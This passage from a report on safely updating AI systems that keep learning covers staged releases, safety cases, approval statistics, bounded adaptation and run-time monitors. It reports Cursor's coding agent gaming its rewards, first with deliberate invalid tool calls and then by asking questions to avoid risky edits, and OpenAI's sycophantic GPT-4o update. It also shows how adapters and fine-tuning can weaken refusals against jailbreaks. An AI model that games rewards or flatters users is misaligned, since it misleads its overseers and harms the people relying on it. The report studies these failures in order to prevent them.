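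Fixed test data can also become outdated as a product changes. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records a February 2026 discussion among regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers, whose views are not MHRA policy. One product they considered was Eye2Gene, a research tool that analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye diseases. As its developers add genes, an old test set covers less of what the tool does. Replacing the test set restores coverage but changes the reference the regulator agreed to. Participants also wanted plans to define when a series of small updates amounts to a new product.

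Language models were harder still, as the workshop found when it examined a National Health Service tool that summarises patients' records. Its developers can change the underlying model, the instructions, the documents it receives or its settings, and a change to any one of these can affect how the others work. The tool may also give different summaries of the same record. Participants thought a plan could cover small changes to the instructions if performance stayed within set limits, but they expected a switch to a new version of the underlying model to fall outside a plan in most cases. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model may have little control over when that switch happens, and participants noted that such changes can happen without being clearly visible.

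## Test every update before release

A change control plan suits a product that changes occasionally and in ways its manufacturer can foresee. Companies that retrain their models weekly or daily can rarely list the changes beforehand, so many use staged updates instead. These let a system keep improving while testers examine a fixed checkpoint before each release.

### From new data to full release

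Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a pipeline of this kind. The company runs more than 400 machine-learning applications on one platform and retrains many of the models daily or weekly. A staged update usually goes through six steps:

1. **Collect data.** Engineers gather recent records from live use and check them for missing values, changed formats and unusual patterns.
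2. **Train a candidate.** The current version continues to serve users while engineers train its possible replacement.
3. **Test it offline.** Engineers run regression tests and safety tests on the candidate. Uber also runs candidates on past production data, which can reveal problems that an average score hides.
4. **Run it in shadow.** The candidate receives the same live inputs as the current version, but users see only the current version's outputs. In 2025 Uber did this for over 75 per cent of its critical online uses.
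5. **Release it to a few users.** Engineers send the candidate a small share of the traffic and watch for errors, delays and poor predictions.
6. **Widen the release or roll back.** If the results stay within set limits, more users receive the candidate. Otherwise the platform restores the last good version.

A shadow run cannot show how people would react to the candidate, because they never see its answers. This is especially limiting for chatbots, where each answer influences what the user writes next. Rollback depends on noticing the problem. Uber's automatic rollback responds to error rates, delays and processor load, and a gradual change in a chatbot's manner would probably affect none of these.

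### A new coding model every five hours

The coding tool Cursor has a five-hour update cycle, which leaves much less time for tests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards, and uses those to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. At full speed, this would produce more than 30 versions a week.

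The training method is one reason for the speed. This kind of reinforcement learning works best on data produced by the same model being trained, so old data become less useful whenever the weights change. A month of review between checkpoints would therefore make training harder, as well as delaying each release. Cursor had already used the method for Tab, its code-completion model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

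Cursor also ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions. With the improved Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest but useful. They do not show whether the code was secure or whether the model still refused harmful requests, and Jackson and colleagues mention no separate safety tests.

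Composer also learned two ways to exploit its rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

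The other exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Such questions are often appropriate, so a single conversation would not necessarily look wrong. Cursor's staff noticed the problem when monitoring showed a fall in the share of responses containing edits. They changed the reward function, and the editing rate stabilised.

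Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a real user will object if the code does not work. The argument is a good one when faults frustrate users, but it does not cover faults that users like or cannot see. For example, a user may be satisfied with working code that has a hidden security flaw.

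### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and then withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

The offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but the ones that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems.

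Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also uses these ratings to judge its A/B tests, so a preference for flattery could influence the training and then improve the test result. The update also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

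OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed its standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began a full rollback to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the updated model's advice.

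OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when the metrics look good. The second promise is probably more important, because an experienced tester might notice the next unexpected fault, which a sycophancy test will not detect.

### Which parts of a safety case survive

A safety-critical product needs a valid safety case after every update. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) explain that current practice would require a full new assessment after each retraining, because even small changes to the data can affect a model unpredictably. They propose transfer assurance, which keeps some parts of the safety case and reassesses the others. It extends the University of York's six-stage method, which was applied earlier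 to a road-sign detector.

Before release, engineers search the safety case for assumptions that could stop being true and build monitors for them. For example, if they trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices, they add a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to change the model, specialists work out which safety claims this affects and record their reasoning in a change impact report. Sometimes they can solve the problem by restricting how people use the system, without retraining it.

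If retraining is necessary, engineers plan it to keep as much of the existing evidence valid as possible. One option is transfer learning, which keeps many of a network's layers fixed and trains the rest on new data. Suppose a road-sign detector has to recognise a new type of sign. The engineers would need to show that they had collected and labelled the new images properly, but they might not need to show this again for the old images.

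Evidence about the model's behaviour is harder to keep. The retrained layers can change the output for any sign, including those the update was not meant to affect, so engineers would still have to retest the whole detector. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally. In *AssuranceOps*, DNV, a company that publishes assurance standards for AI, proposes connecting the safety case to the release pipeline so that every change prompts a review of the evidence. This would help keep the case up to date, but it gives no general rule for deciding which evidence still holds.

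Researchers at the US Naval Air Warfare Center have tried building such checks into the system itself. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, designed a framework for automatic deck tracking on aircraft carriers. It combines several image classifiers, each with an active set of weights that keeps learning and a reserved set that changes less often. The active weights can replace the reserved ones only under three conditions:

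- A human supervisor approves, unless the operator has switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operator has chosen to maximise performance.

A monitor also uses a fixed test set to check for catastrophic forgetting, and it can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. Live images have no labels, so the monitor cannot measure accuracy on them and relies on indirect signs such as the classifiers' confidence.

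Goodman and colleagues tested the framework on images of rotated digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees was 100 per cent accurate between 10 and 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent accurate between 90 and 120. Retraining kept the system accurate well outside its original range when the incoming images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. The experiments were small and far simpler than a carrier deck, but they illustrate that with any staged update, conditions may change before the new version is ready.

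### Small losses that add up

A model's quality can fall even if every update passes its tests. Release tests often allow a small loss, partly because an update that makes the model slightly worse in one respect may make it better in another. If engineers compare each version only with the one before it, these losses can add up. Medical researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

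Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose.

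In Feng and colleagues' first simulation, a developer repeatedly proposed updates that lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The developer alternated which measure fell, so after two updates both were 1.25 points lower. The simulation lasted 200 time steps. The first step supplied 200 new observations for testing, and each later step supplied ten more than the one before. They ran the simulation 50 times for each approval rule.

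When updates were compared only with the latest approved version, about nine passed on average. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 in the original version to 0.715 in the final one, which would therefore miss about 73 more of every 1,000 ill patients.

Comparing each update with the original version prevented most of this decline. But the rule did badly in a second simulation, where the proposed models improved for 15 steps, then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement. The original was so weak that later versions could lose much of their progress and still beat it. Feng and colleagues therefore proposed comparing each update with every version approved so far, while limiting the expected number of bad approvals over a set period.

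| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with all approved versions and limit errors | 0.778 | 0.799 |

The last rule did well in both cases and delayed good updates only slightly. In another simulation, where every update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 under this rule and 0.771 when updates only had to match the latest version.

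The rule's main weakness is that it assumes a stable population. When Feng and colleagues let the relative quality of the models change over time, the rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating. This problem is serious because changing conditions are a common reason to update a model, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses it. The 2019 study suggests a compromise in which experts do a full review every couple of years and an automatic rule handles the updates in between.

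*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that when a manufacturer retrains a model on new data, China's medical-device regulator compares its performance with that of the last registered version. A statistically significant difference makes the update a major change, which needs a new submission. This fixed baseline makes it harder for small losses to accumulate, but a real decline may not be statistically significant if the test is small.

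### When a test set wears out

Labelled test data are expensive, so developers often use the same set to test many updates. They learn a little about that set from each result, and may gradually choose changes that suit its peculiarities without improving the model.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a team that included four FDA researchers, simulated an extreme case in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. They started with the best possible model, so any change would make it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and learned only whether each change passed. When a change passed, the developer went further in the same direction.

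Using an ordinary significance test for each change gave a 75 per cent chance of approving at least one inferior update. The performance measure was AUC, which shows how well a model separates positive from negative cases, with 1 being perfect. By the end, the tests suggested that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

One remedy is to tell developers only whether an update passed, not its score. The simulation shows that this is not enough, so the pass mark must also become stricter. A simple correction has to allow for every possible sequence of passes and failures. For 15 updates, that means 32,767 possible tests, and the resulting pass mark blocks many good updates. The 2022 study offers less severe corrections that account for earlier approvals and the similarity between versions. In a simulation where most updates were beneficial, the simple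 correction approved an average of two out of 15. The best alternative approved 5.5, but it required the developer to specify an updating procedure in advance. This is a statistical argument for planning updates in advance, as the FDA already asks developers to do.

A test can also mislead developers who are not trying to beat it. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied the common practice of choosing the best-scoring candidate and accepting it if it beats the current model on the same data. Across five collections of data sets, 12.5 to 25.6 per cent of accepted updates brought no improvement on separate data. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38 to 64 per cent.

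Sunaryono proposes choosing an update on two-thirds of the data and testing it on the remaining third, then repeating the process so that each third serves as the test. The update passes only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a set margin. This reduced false improvements to at most 1.7 per cent of accepted updates. But useful updates might rarely pass at a company like Cursor, which improves its model through many small steps.

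Another solution is to use new test data for every update. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, tested this on an AI agent that decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance to the body. The agent was supposed to declare a false match in no more than 5 per cent of cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed ten successive updates in each of 20 runs. With a fixed benchmark, four runs released a version that exceeded this limit. None did so in a second example, an agent that evaluates changes to a shopping app, because the benchmark happened to cover the situations in which the bad updates failed.

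Sun and colleagues then generated new simulated data for each update and divided a fixed error allowance among all the updates. No version released in any run of either example exceeded the limit. The method works only where engineers can simulate realistic cases, and any memory that affects the agent's decisions must not change between releases.

Where simulation is impractical, live use can supply new cases, but people may have to label them. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses a shadow run to reduce this work. If the old and new versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a label would not help to compare them. If ρ is the share of inputs on which they disagree and Δ is the difference in their error rates, then

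|Δ| ≤ ρ.

Two versions of a model can differ in accuracy only through the inputs on which they disagree, so versions that disagree on 0.3 per cent of inputs cannot differ in accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points. In Balachandran's experiments, 56 per cent of harmless updates needed no labels. Audits that did need labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case.

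The method can control the risk of a wrong verdict over an unlimited series of updates, but it compares each version only with its predecessor and tolerates a small loss. If the tolerance is one percentage point, ten updates could each lose 0.9 points and still be within the limit, leaving the model nine points less accurate. An occasional comparison with a much older version would reveal the accumulated loss. Balachandran also excludes open-ended chat, where two differently worded answers can be equally good, so the method is little help in testing updates to an assistant like ChatGPT.

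## Limit what may change: bounded adaptation

Bounded adaptation lets a system learn during use without anyone testing each update first, but limits what the learning can change so that some of the original safety evidence still applies.

Developers can set three kinds of limits. A component limit freezes most of the system and lets learning alter only a named part, such as a small addition to the weights or a file of notes. A distance limit restricts how far the weights or outputs can move from those of the assessed version. An effect limit passes the learning system's outputs through a simpler, independent safeguard that clips or replaces unsafe ones, whatever the system has learned.

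### A frozen core with a small adapter

An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers that developers attach to a model while its original weights stay frozen. A common kind for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix W. With a LoRA adapter, the layer computes

(W + BA)*x* = W*x* + BA*x*.

W keeps the values that testers examined, and learning changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter has a B of 4,096 by 8 and an A of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. Training usually starts with B at zero, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the assessed one.

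This arrangement makes changes easy to undo, because removing the adapter restores the assessed weights. It is also practical for an operator to store a daily copy of every user's adapter.

Freezing W does not freeze the model's behaviour, however, because the output depends on the sum. Let *v* be a direction of length 1 in the layer's input, and suppose that it helps to trigger refusals. An adapter of rank 1 with A = *v*ᵀ and B = −W*v* gives

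(W + BA)*v* = W*v* − W*v* = 0.

The layer no longer responds to *v*, although W is unchanged. Ordinary training is unlikely to cancel the response so exactly, but it can weaken a refusal in the same way. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) therefore also protects the adapter parameters to which safe behaviour is most sensitive.

### Learning that people can read

A text memory is another way to confine learning to one component. People can read the notes to see what an assistant has retained, and the notes are easy to correct. A filter can check what the assistant kept as well as what users showed it. Deleting all the notes returns the assistant to its assessed state. Unbounded weight updates have none of these advantages. They can move a model arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint, and nobody can read the weights like a text file to find a change in the model's goals.

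Some safety researchers therefore want text memory to become the standard before weight updates do. Developers would then build their debugging and sharing tools around readable notes, so they would need a larger performance gain to justify switching to an opaque method later.

Text memory also has drawbacks. Notes can cause harm even when the weights never change, and they are easy to copy, so a bad lesson in a shared file can reach many agents. Even if the memory is readable, a developer still has to limit its size and decide who may write to it, since nobody will read several million words. Some researchers doubt that text can carry everything a system would need to learn for the hardest work, such as original research in mathematics.

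Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests a similar separation inside the model, in which "stable" components would encode safe behaviour and "plastic" components would learn from deployment. Today's language models lack this structure, so developers would have to build it into new models or find a way to add it to existing ones. Barez acknowledges that the idea is not fully developed.

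### Why a small weight change can matter

A limit on weight distance is easy to check. The operator subtracts the assessed weights from the current ones, measures the size of the difference, and stops the system from learning further if it exceeds a threshold. It is harder to choose a threshold that indicates how much the system's behaviour has changed.

Suppose an update shifts the output of an early layer by 0.001, and each of the 20 layers after it can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5. The shift can then grow to

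0.001 × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3.3.

That is a worst case, since layers can also shrink differences. But a threshold that rules out the worst case may be too tight to allow useful learning. Language models can also amplify differences as they write, because each token they produce becomes part of the next input. A small shift that changes "I can't" to "I can" at the start of an answer may change the rest of the answer.

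Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, derive a bound for a single layer. Let *h* be the layer's input and *y* its output, and write Δ for the change since the assessed version. For small changes, approximately,

‖Δ*y*‖ ≤ *c* (‖W₀‖ ‖Δ*h*‖ + ‖ΔW‖ ‖*h*₀‖),

where W₀ and *h*₀ are the original weights and input, and *c* is the steepest slope of the layer's activation function. The second term comes from changes to the layer's own weights. The first comes from changes in earlier layers, which alter the input that this layer receives. A completely frozen layer can therefore pass on a change and enlarge it. Peng and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit both the weights and the internal signals. Their argument applies when at least some layers keep learning, because a model with every layer frozen produces the same signals for the same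 input.

Developers can instead measure how far the outputs have moved, by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing the answers. This is closer to what matters for safety, but it covers only the prompts they try. An average can also hide a rare change. If one answer in 10,000 changes, the average distance is tiny, even if the new answer explains how to make a weapon. Barez proposes "drift bounds" that would trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its assessed state, but notes that no mature theory exists for setting them.

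### Experiments on protecting safe behaviour

In several recent experiments, researchers have tried to protect the weights behind a model's refusals while the rest of the model learns something new. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) first tried the simplest method, which was to freeze the weights that seemed most relevant to safety and train the others on a new task. They used a safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. After the training, they sent it harmful requests, some plain and some disguised with three jailbreak techniques (ways of getting round refusals).

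With no weights frozen, 53.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Freezing 10 per cent of the weights reduced this to 34.0 per cent, freezing 30 per cent to 21.4, and freezing half to 18.4. Going from 30 to 50 per cent frozen therefore lowered the success rate by only three percentage points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to safety information being spread across many weights, so that training can overwrite some of it wherever the developer sets the cutoff for freezing.

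Their remedy is to express the weights in different coordinates before choosing which to freeze. For each layer, they record the internal signals that harmful prompts and refusals produce, and find the directions in which these signals vary most. They rewrite the weight matrix in terms of those directions, which concentrates more of the safety information in fewer numbers. Then they freeze the numbers that matter most for refusals and train the rest. With 10 per cent of these numbers frozen, 14.7 per cent of attacks succeeded, a lower rate than with half the weights frozen in the original coordinates.

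A second set of tests started from Meta's own chat version of the model and taught it to solve school mathematics problems:

| Training method | Successful attacks (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Freeze important weights, original coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| Freeze important weights, new coordinates | 6.9 | 39.0 |
| AsFT, which penalises movement away from a safe direction | 5.3 | 19.7 |
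| SafeDelta, which edits the weights after training | 5.6 | 19.8 |
| SN-Tune, which freezes "safety neurons" | 27.2 | 39.0 |

AsFT and SafeDelta gave slightly better protection than the new coordinates but roughly halved the model's accuracy. The new coordinates had a smaller advantage here than in the first experiment, and they slightly reduced accuracy. SN-Tune did worse than no protection. The gap was larger on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where 54.4 per cent of attacks succeeded after SN-Tune and 9.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. An assessor should therefore ask for test results rather than accept a developer's statement that it has frozen the safety-relevant parts.

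Peng and colleagues limit changes to both weights and internal features. They permit weight updates only in directions that harmful prompts barely activate. If X contains a layer's inputs from a set of harmful prompts, the update ΔW must satisfy ΔWX ≈ 0, so the layer's response to those inputs hardly changes. A second rule penalises changes in internal features that accompany refusals. They scored each model by the share of its answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Averaged over three tasks on Llama-2-7B, the score was 52.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent with both limits, while task accuracy stayed at 85 per cent. A method that freezes whole "safety layers" scored 24.5 per cent, and its accuracy fell to 70 per cent.

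The protection weakened as the share of harmful training data grew. The model gave unsafe answers 10.5 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the data was harmful, and 30.8 per cent of the time when half was. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also increased the rate of unsafe answers, from 35 to 68 per cent. A bound may therefore fail for an assistant that learns quickly from strangers, even if it holds for slow learning from clean data.

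Another option is to keep the model's outputs close to its earlier ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and tests established remedies for it. The most successful was DER, which replays stored examples during training and penalises the model for departing from its earlier outputs on them. Across three tasks and three model families, fewer attacks succeeded after fine-tuning with these remedies than after standard fine-tuning, whether the user data was harmless or poisoned.

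All these experiments used small models, with at most 13 billion weights, and fine-tuned them for a limited period. They do not show what happens after months of updates, when small losses could add up as they do in a series of staged releases. The results are promising for developers who want to reduce the damage from learning, but a model needs other safeguards too if 7 per cent of attacks on it still succeed.

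### Limiting effects instead

An effect limit avoids the problem of relating weights to behaviour. For example, an adaptive controller might recommend doses of a drug. A certified formula calculates a dose *d* for the patient, and a short program keeps the final dose between 0.9*d* and 1.1*d*. If the formula gives 50 units and the controller recommends 500, the patient receives 55. The assessor has to check the formula, the program, and whether every dose in the permitted range is safe. The safety argument does not depend on the controller's weights, so they can change after every patient.

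The limit has to be measured from the certified dose. If each dose could instead exceed the previous one by 10 per cent, the dose could more than double in eight steps. The limit also blocks good corrections. A patient who needs 30 per cent less than the formula gives will still receive at least 90 per cent of the formula's dose.

Many machines cannot use a fixed range, because whether an action is safe depends on the situation. Engineers then use run-time assurance, which checks a system while it operates and intervenes before it becomes unsafe. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified, with a simpler verified fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a rule that switches in both directions:

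1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks the state of the machine and the proposed action.
3. If the action could lead to an unsafe state, the switch hands control to the fallback.
4. Once the machine is safe and stable again, the switch can return control to the complex controller.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach to certification that puts most of the burden of proof on the fallback, the monitor and the switching rule. The purpose, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), is to restrict the learned controller's authority without having to verify the controller. This makes the design attractive for continual learning.

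The switching rule is the hardest part to design, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the fallback has to take over at least 42 metres from an obstacle. Switching later causes a crash, while switching much earlier means using the fallback when the better controller could still drive safely. The design in the 2022 study calculates during operation which states the vehicle could reach within a short time.

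*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier version of Simplex, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* itself applies the idea to perception, which matters because a monitor cannot respond to an obstacle the sensors have missed.

A verified fallback may also be unavailable. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. In their case study, the method kept groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks from colliding, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

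Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, where a system will sometimes try a dangerous action to find out what happens. A shield uses a model of the surroundings to identify actions that could lead to a forbidden state. It either removes those actions from the system's options or replaces one if the system chooses it. A warehouse robot could then experiment with routes without entering a walkway that people are using. This protection depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. The robot may also keep choosing bad actions because it never experiences their consequences, so engineers cannot assume that the shield will become unnecessary.

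### Learning in flight: NASA's F-15

NASA tested bounded learning in a piloted aircraft, a heavily modified F-15 with extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* on 2006 flights of a system meant to help pilots control a damaged aeroplane. The system received no information about what had failed. It compared the aircraft's response with the response the pilot should have felt, and learned from the difference.

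Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to the normal control commands. The rule for updating their weights ran every 0.0125 seconds. The conventional control laws remained available as a fallback.

Each weight in the networks had a maximum size, and "dead zones" stopped the networks from learning from small errors. Engineers set these zones at 120 per cent of the errors seen in simulations of fairly aggressive flying without a failure. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) also describes a monitor that returned the aircraft to conventional control if its speed, angle, acceleration or another quantity left a set range.

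This monitor was inadequate on its own. The engineers were most concerned about a hardover, a sudden and sustained command to move a control surface as far as it will go. When they inserted a hardover in pitch, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. A similar fault in roll never triggered the monitor because the sideways acceleration stayed below the monitor's limit.

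The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which places a moving window around the network's command. The command can change at full speed inside the window, but the window follows it only slowly, so the limiter permits a gradual correction for a damaged surface and blocks a sudden lurch. If the command keeps hitting the edge of the window, the limiter stops the learning and then restores conventional control. With this limiter, the same pitch fault produced about 2.3 g.

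Larson and colleagues tested the limiter in simulation against worst-case network behaviour. In separate runs, they inserted a hardover at each half-second of a manoeuvre (40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre) and checked the loads on the airframe. This evidence did not depend on what the networks might learn. But in a few cases the limiter disengaged the networks almost immediately, typically for the largest simulated failures, when the pilot would have needed the most help.

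The flights had mixed results. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe tests with one half of the tail's main control surface, the stabilator, frozen in place. A command to raise the nose then produced half the usual effect and rolled the aircraft. Learning generally improved the pitch response, and in one case it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. But in two tests, one of the two pilots experienced a side-to-side oscillation and rated fine control in roll at 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without learning, the same pilot had rated it at 4 and 3 for those failures.

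The limits contributed to this problem. Using the recorded weights, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network. Increasing a weight in the roll network would have corrected the oscillation, and the weight limit allowed the increase, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, so the network never learned the correction. Another weight reached its limit, which may have held back the improvement in pitch.

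In later flights, engineers changed how the canards responded, to imitate damage that makes an aircraft unstable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured the phase margin, the extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. In the most severe failure flown with learning, the margin was 17.4 degrees without learning and 46.3 degrees with it. But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. Bosworth warned that further learning of this kind could eventually make the controller interact badly with vibrations in the airframe.

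The programme is good evidence that engineers can make unproven learning acceptable for a test flight by building a strong limiter and a fallback around it. It is weaker evidence that the learning was ready for use, because the tests involved two pilots, simulated failures and a restricted range of speeds and heights. NASA's engineers kept improving the controller, as Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

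### Objections to bounded adaptation

Critics can object that nobody knows how to define a safe output for a general-purpose system. An aircraft has limits on acceleration and a drug has a range of safe doses, but the same explanation of a software flaw may help one user repair a system and another attack it. *GURU* applies the Simplex pattern to teams of AI agents in engineering and operations, where a validated solver or collision-avoidance program can serve as the fallback. An assistant that gives advice on divorce or depression has no such program to fall back on. It could refuse or give the assessed version's answer instead, but a monitor would first have to recognise that the new answer was bad. Refusing may itself harm a user who needs urgent medical help.

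Effect limits are more practical for an assistant's actions than for its words. A company could prevent a customer-service assistant from issuing a refund above £50, whatever the assistant has learned. It would also need a limit on the total, because 1,000 refunds of £50 would cost £50,000. These limits reduce the damage the assistant can do if it learns the wrong thing, but they don't cover most of what it says.

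Tight limits also make a system less useful. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes this as an inherent drawback of freezing safety-critical parameters, and the experiments on language models show it for several methods. The F-15 illustrates a harder version of the problem, in which engineers base the limits on the failures they expect, but learning is most valuable in unexpected ones. They can widen the limits as they gain experience, but each change needs new safety evidence.

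Finally, competition may loosen the limits. If a rival's agents with unrestricted weight updates turn out to be much more capable, a cautious developer will be under pressure to follow. Open-weight models make this more likely, because anyone who downloads one can remove its limits. Developers might also keep unrestricted learners for internal research and sell only bounded versions, which would protect customers but leave the riskier systems where outsiders have least access. The pressure to loosen limits would be weaker if notes and small adapters proved good enough for most jobs.

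## Assure the learning procedure instead of each model

Bounded adaptation limits what learning can change. Another approach lets a model change freely but controls which changed models reach users. If a developer can show that the learning procedure has only a small, known probability of releasing an unsafe model, nobody needs to write a separate safety argument for each model.

The procedure still tests every model, as in a staged update. But the safety argument is about the procedure, so it also covers models that do not exist yet. The FDA's modification protocol, which fixes the tests and pass marks in advance, uses a similar idea. The methods in this section add an explicit limit on the probability of a bad release.

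### Seldonian algorithms

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known form of this approach, Seldonian algorithms. The user of a Seldonian algorithm defines a kind of harm and chooses the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return a model that causes that harm.

Let D be the data, *a* the learning algorithm and *a*(D) the model it returns. The function *g* measures harm, and a value of zero or less is acceptable. If a model may make dangerous errors in at most 7 per cent of cases, for example, *g* is its true error rate minus 0.07. The algorithm must satisfy

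Pr(*g*(*a*(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability comes from chance variation in the data. If δ were 0.05 and a developer repeated the whole process with many independent data sets, on average at most one repetition in 20 would release an unacceptable model.

A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

1. **Split the data.** The algorithm sets part of the data aside for the safety test.
2. **Select a candidate.** It uses the rest to find one model that should perform well and pass the test.
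3. **Run the safety test.** It uses the reserved data to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is acceptable, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

As in *BRIDGE*, the split keeps the data used to choose a candidate out of its test.

Hoeffding's inequality is one way to calculate the bound. If a model makes errors in a share *p* of *n* fresh, independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is no higher than

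*p* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

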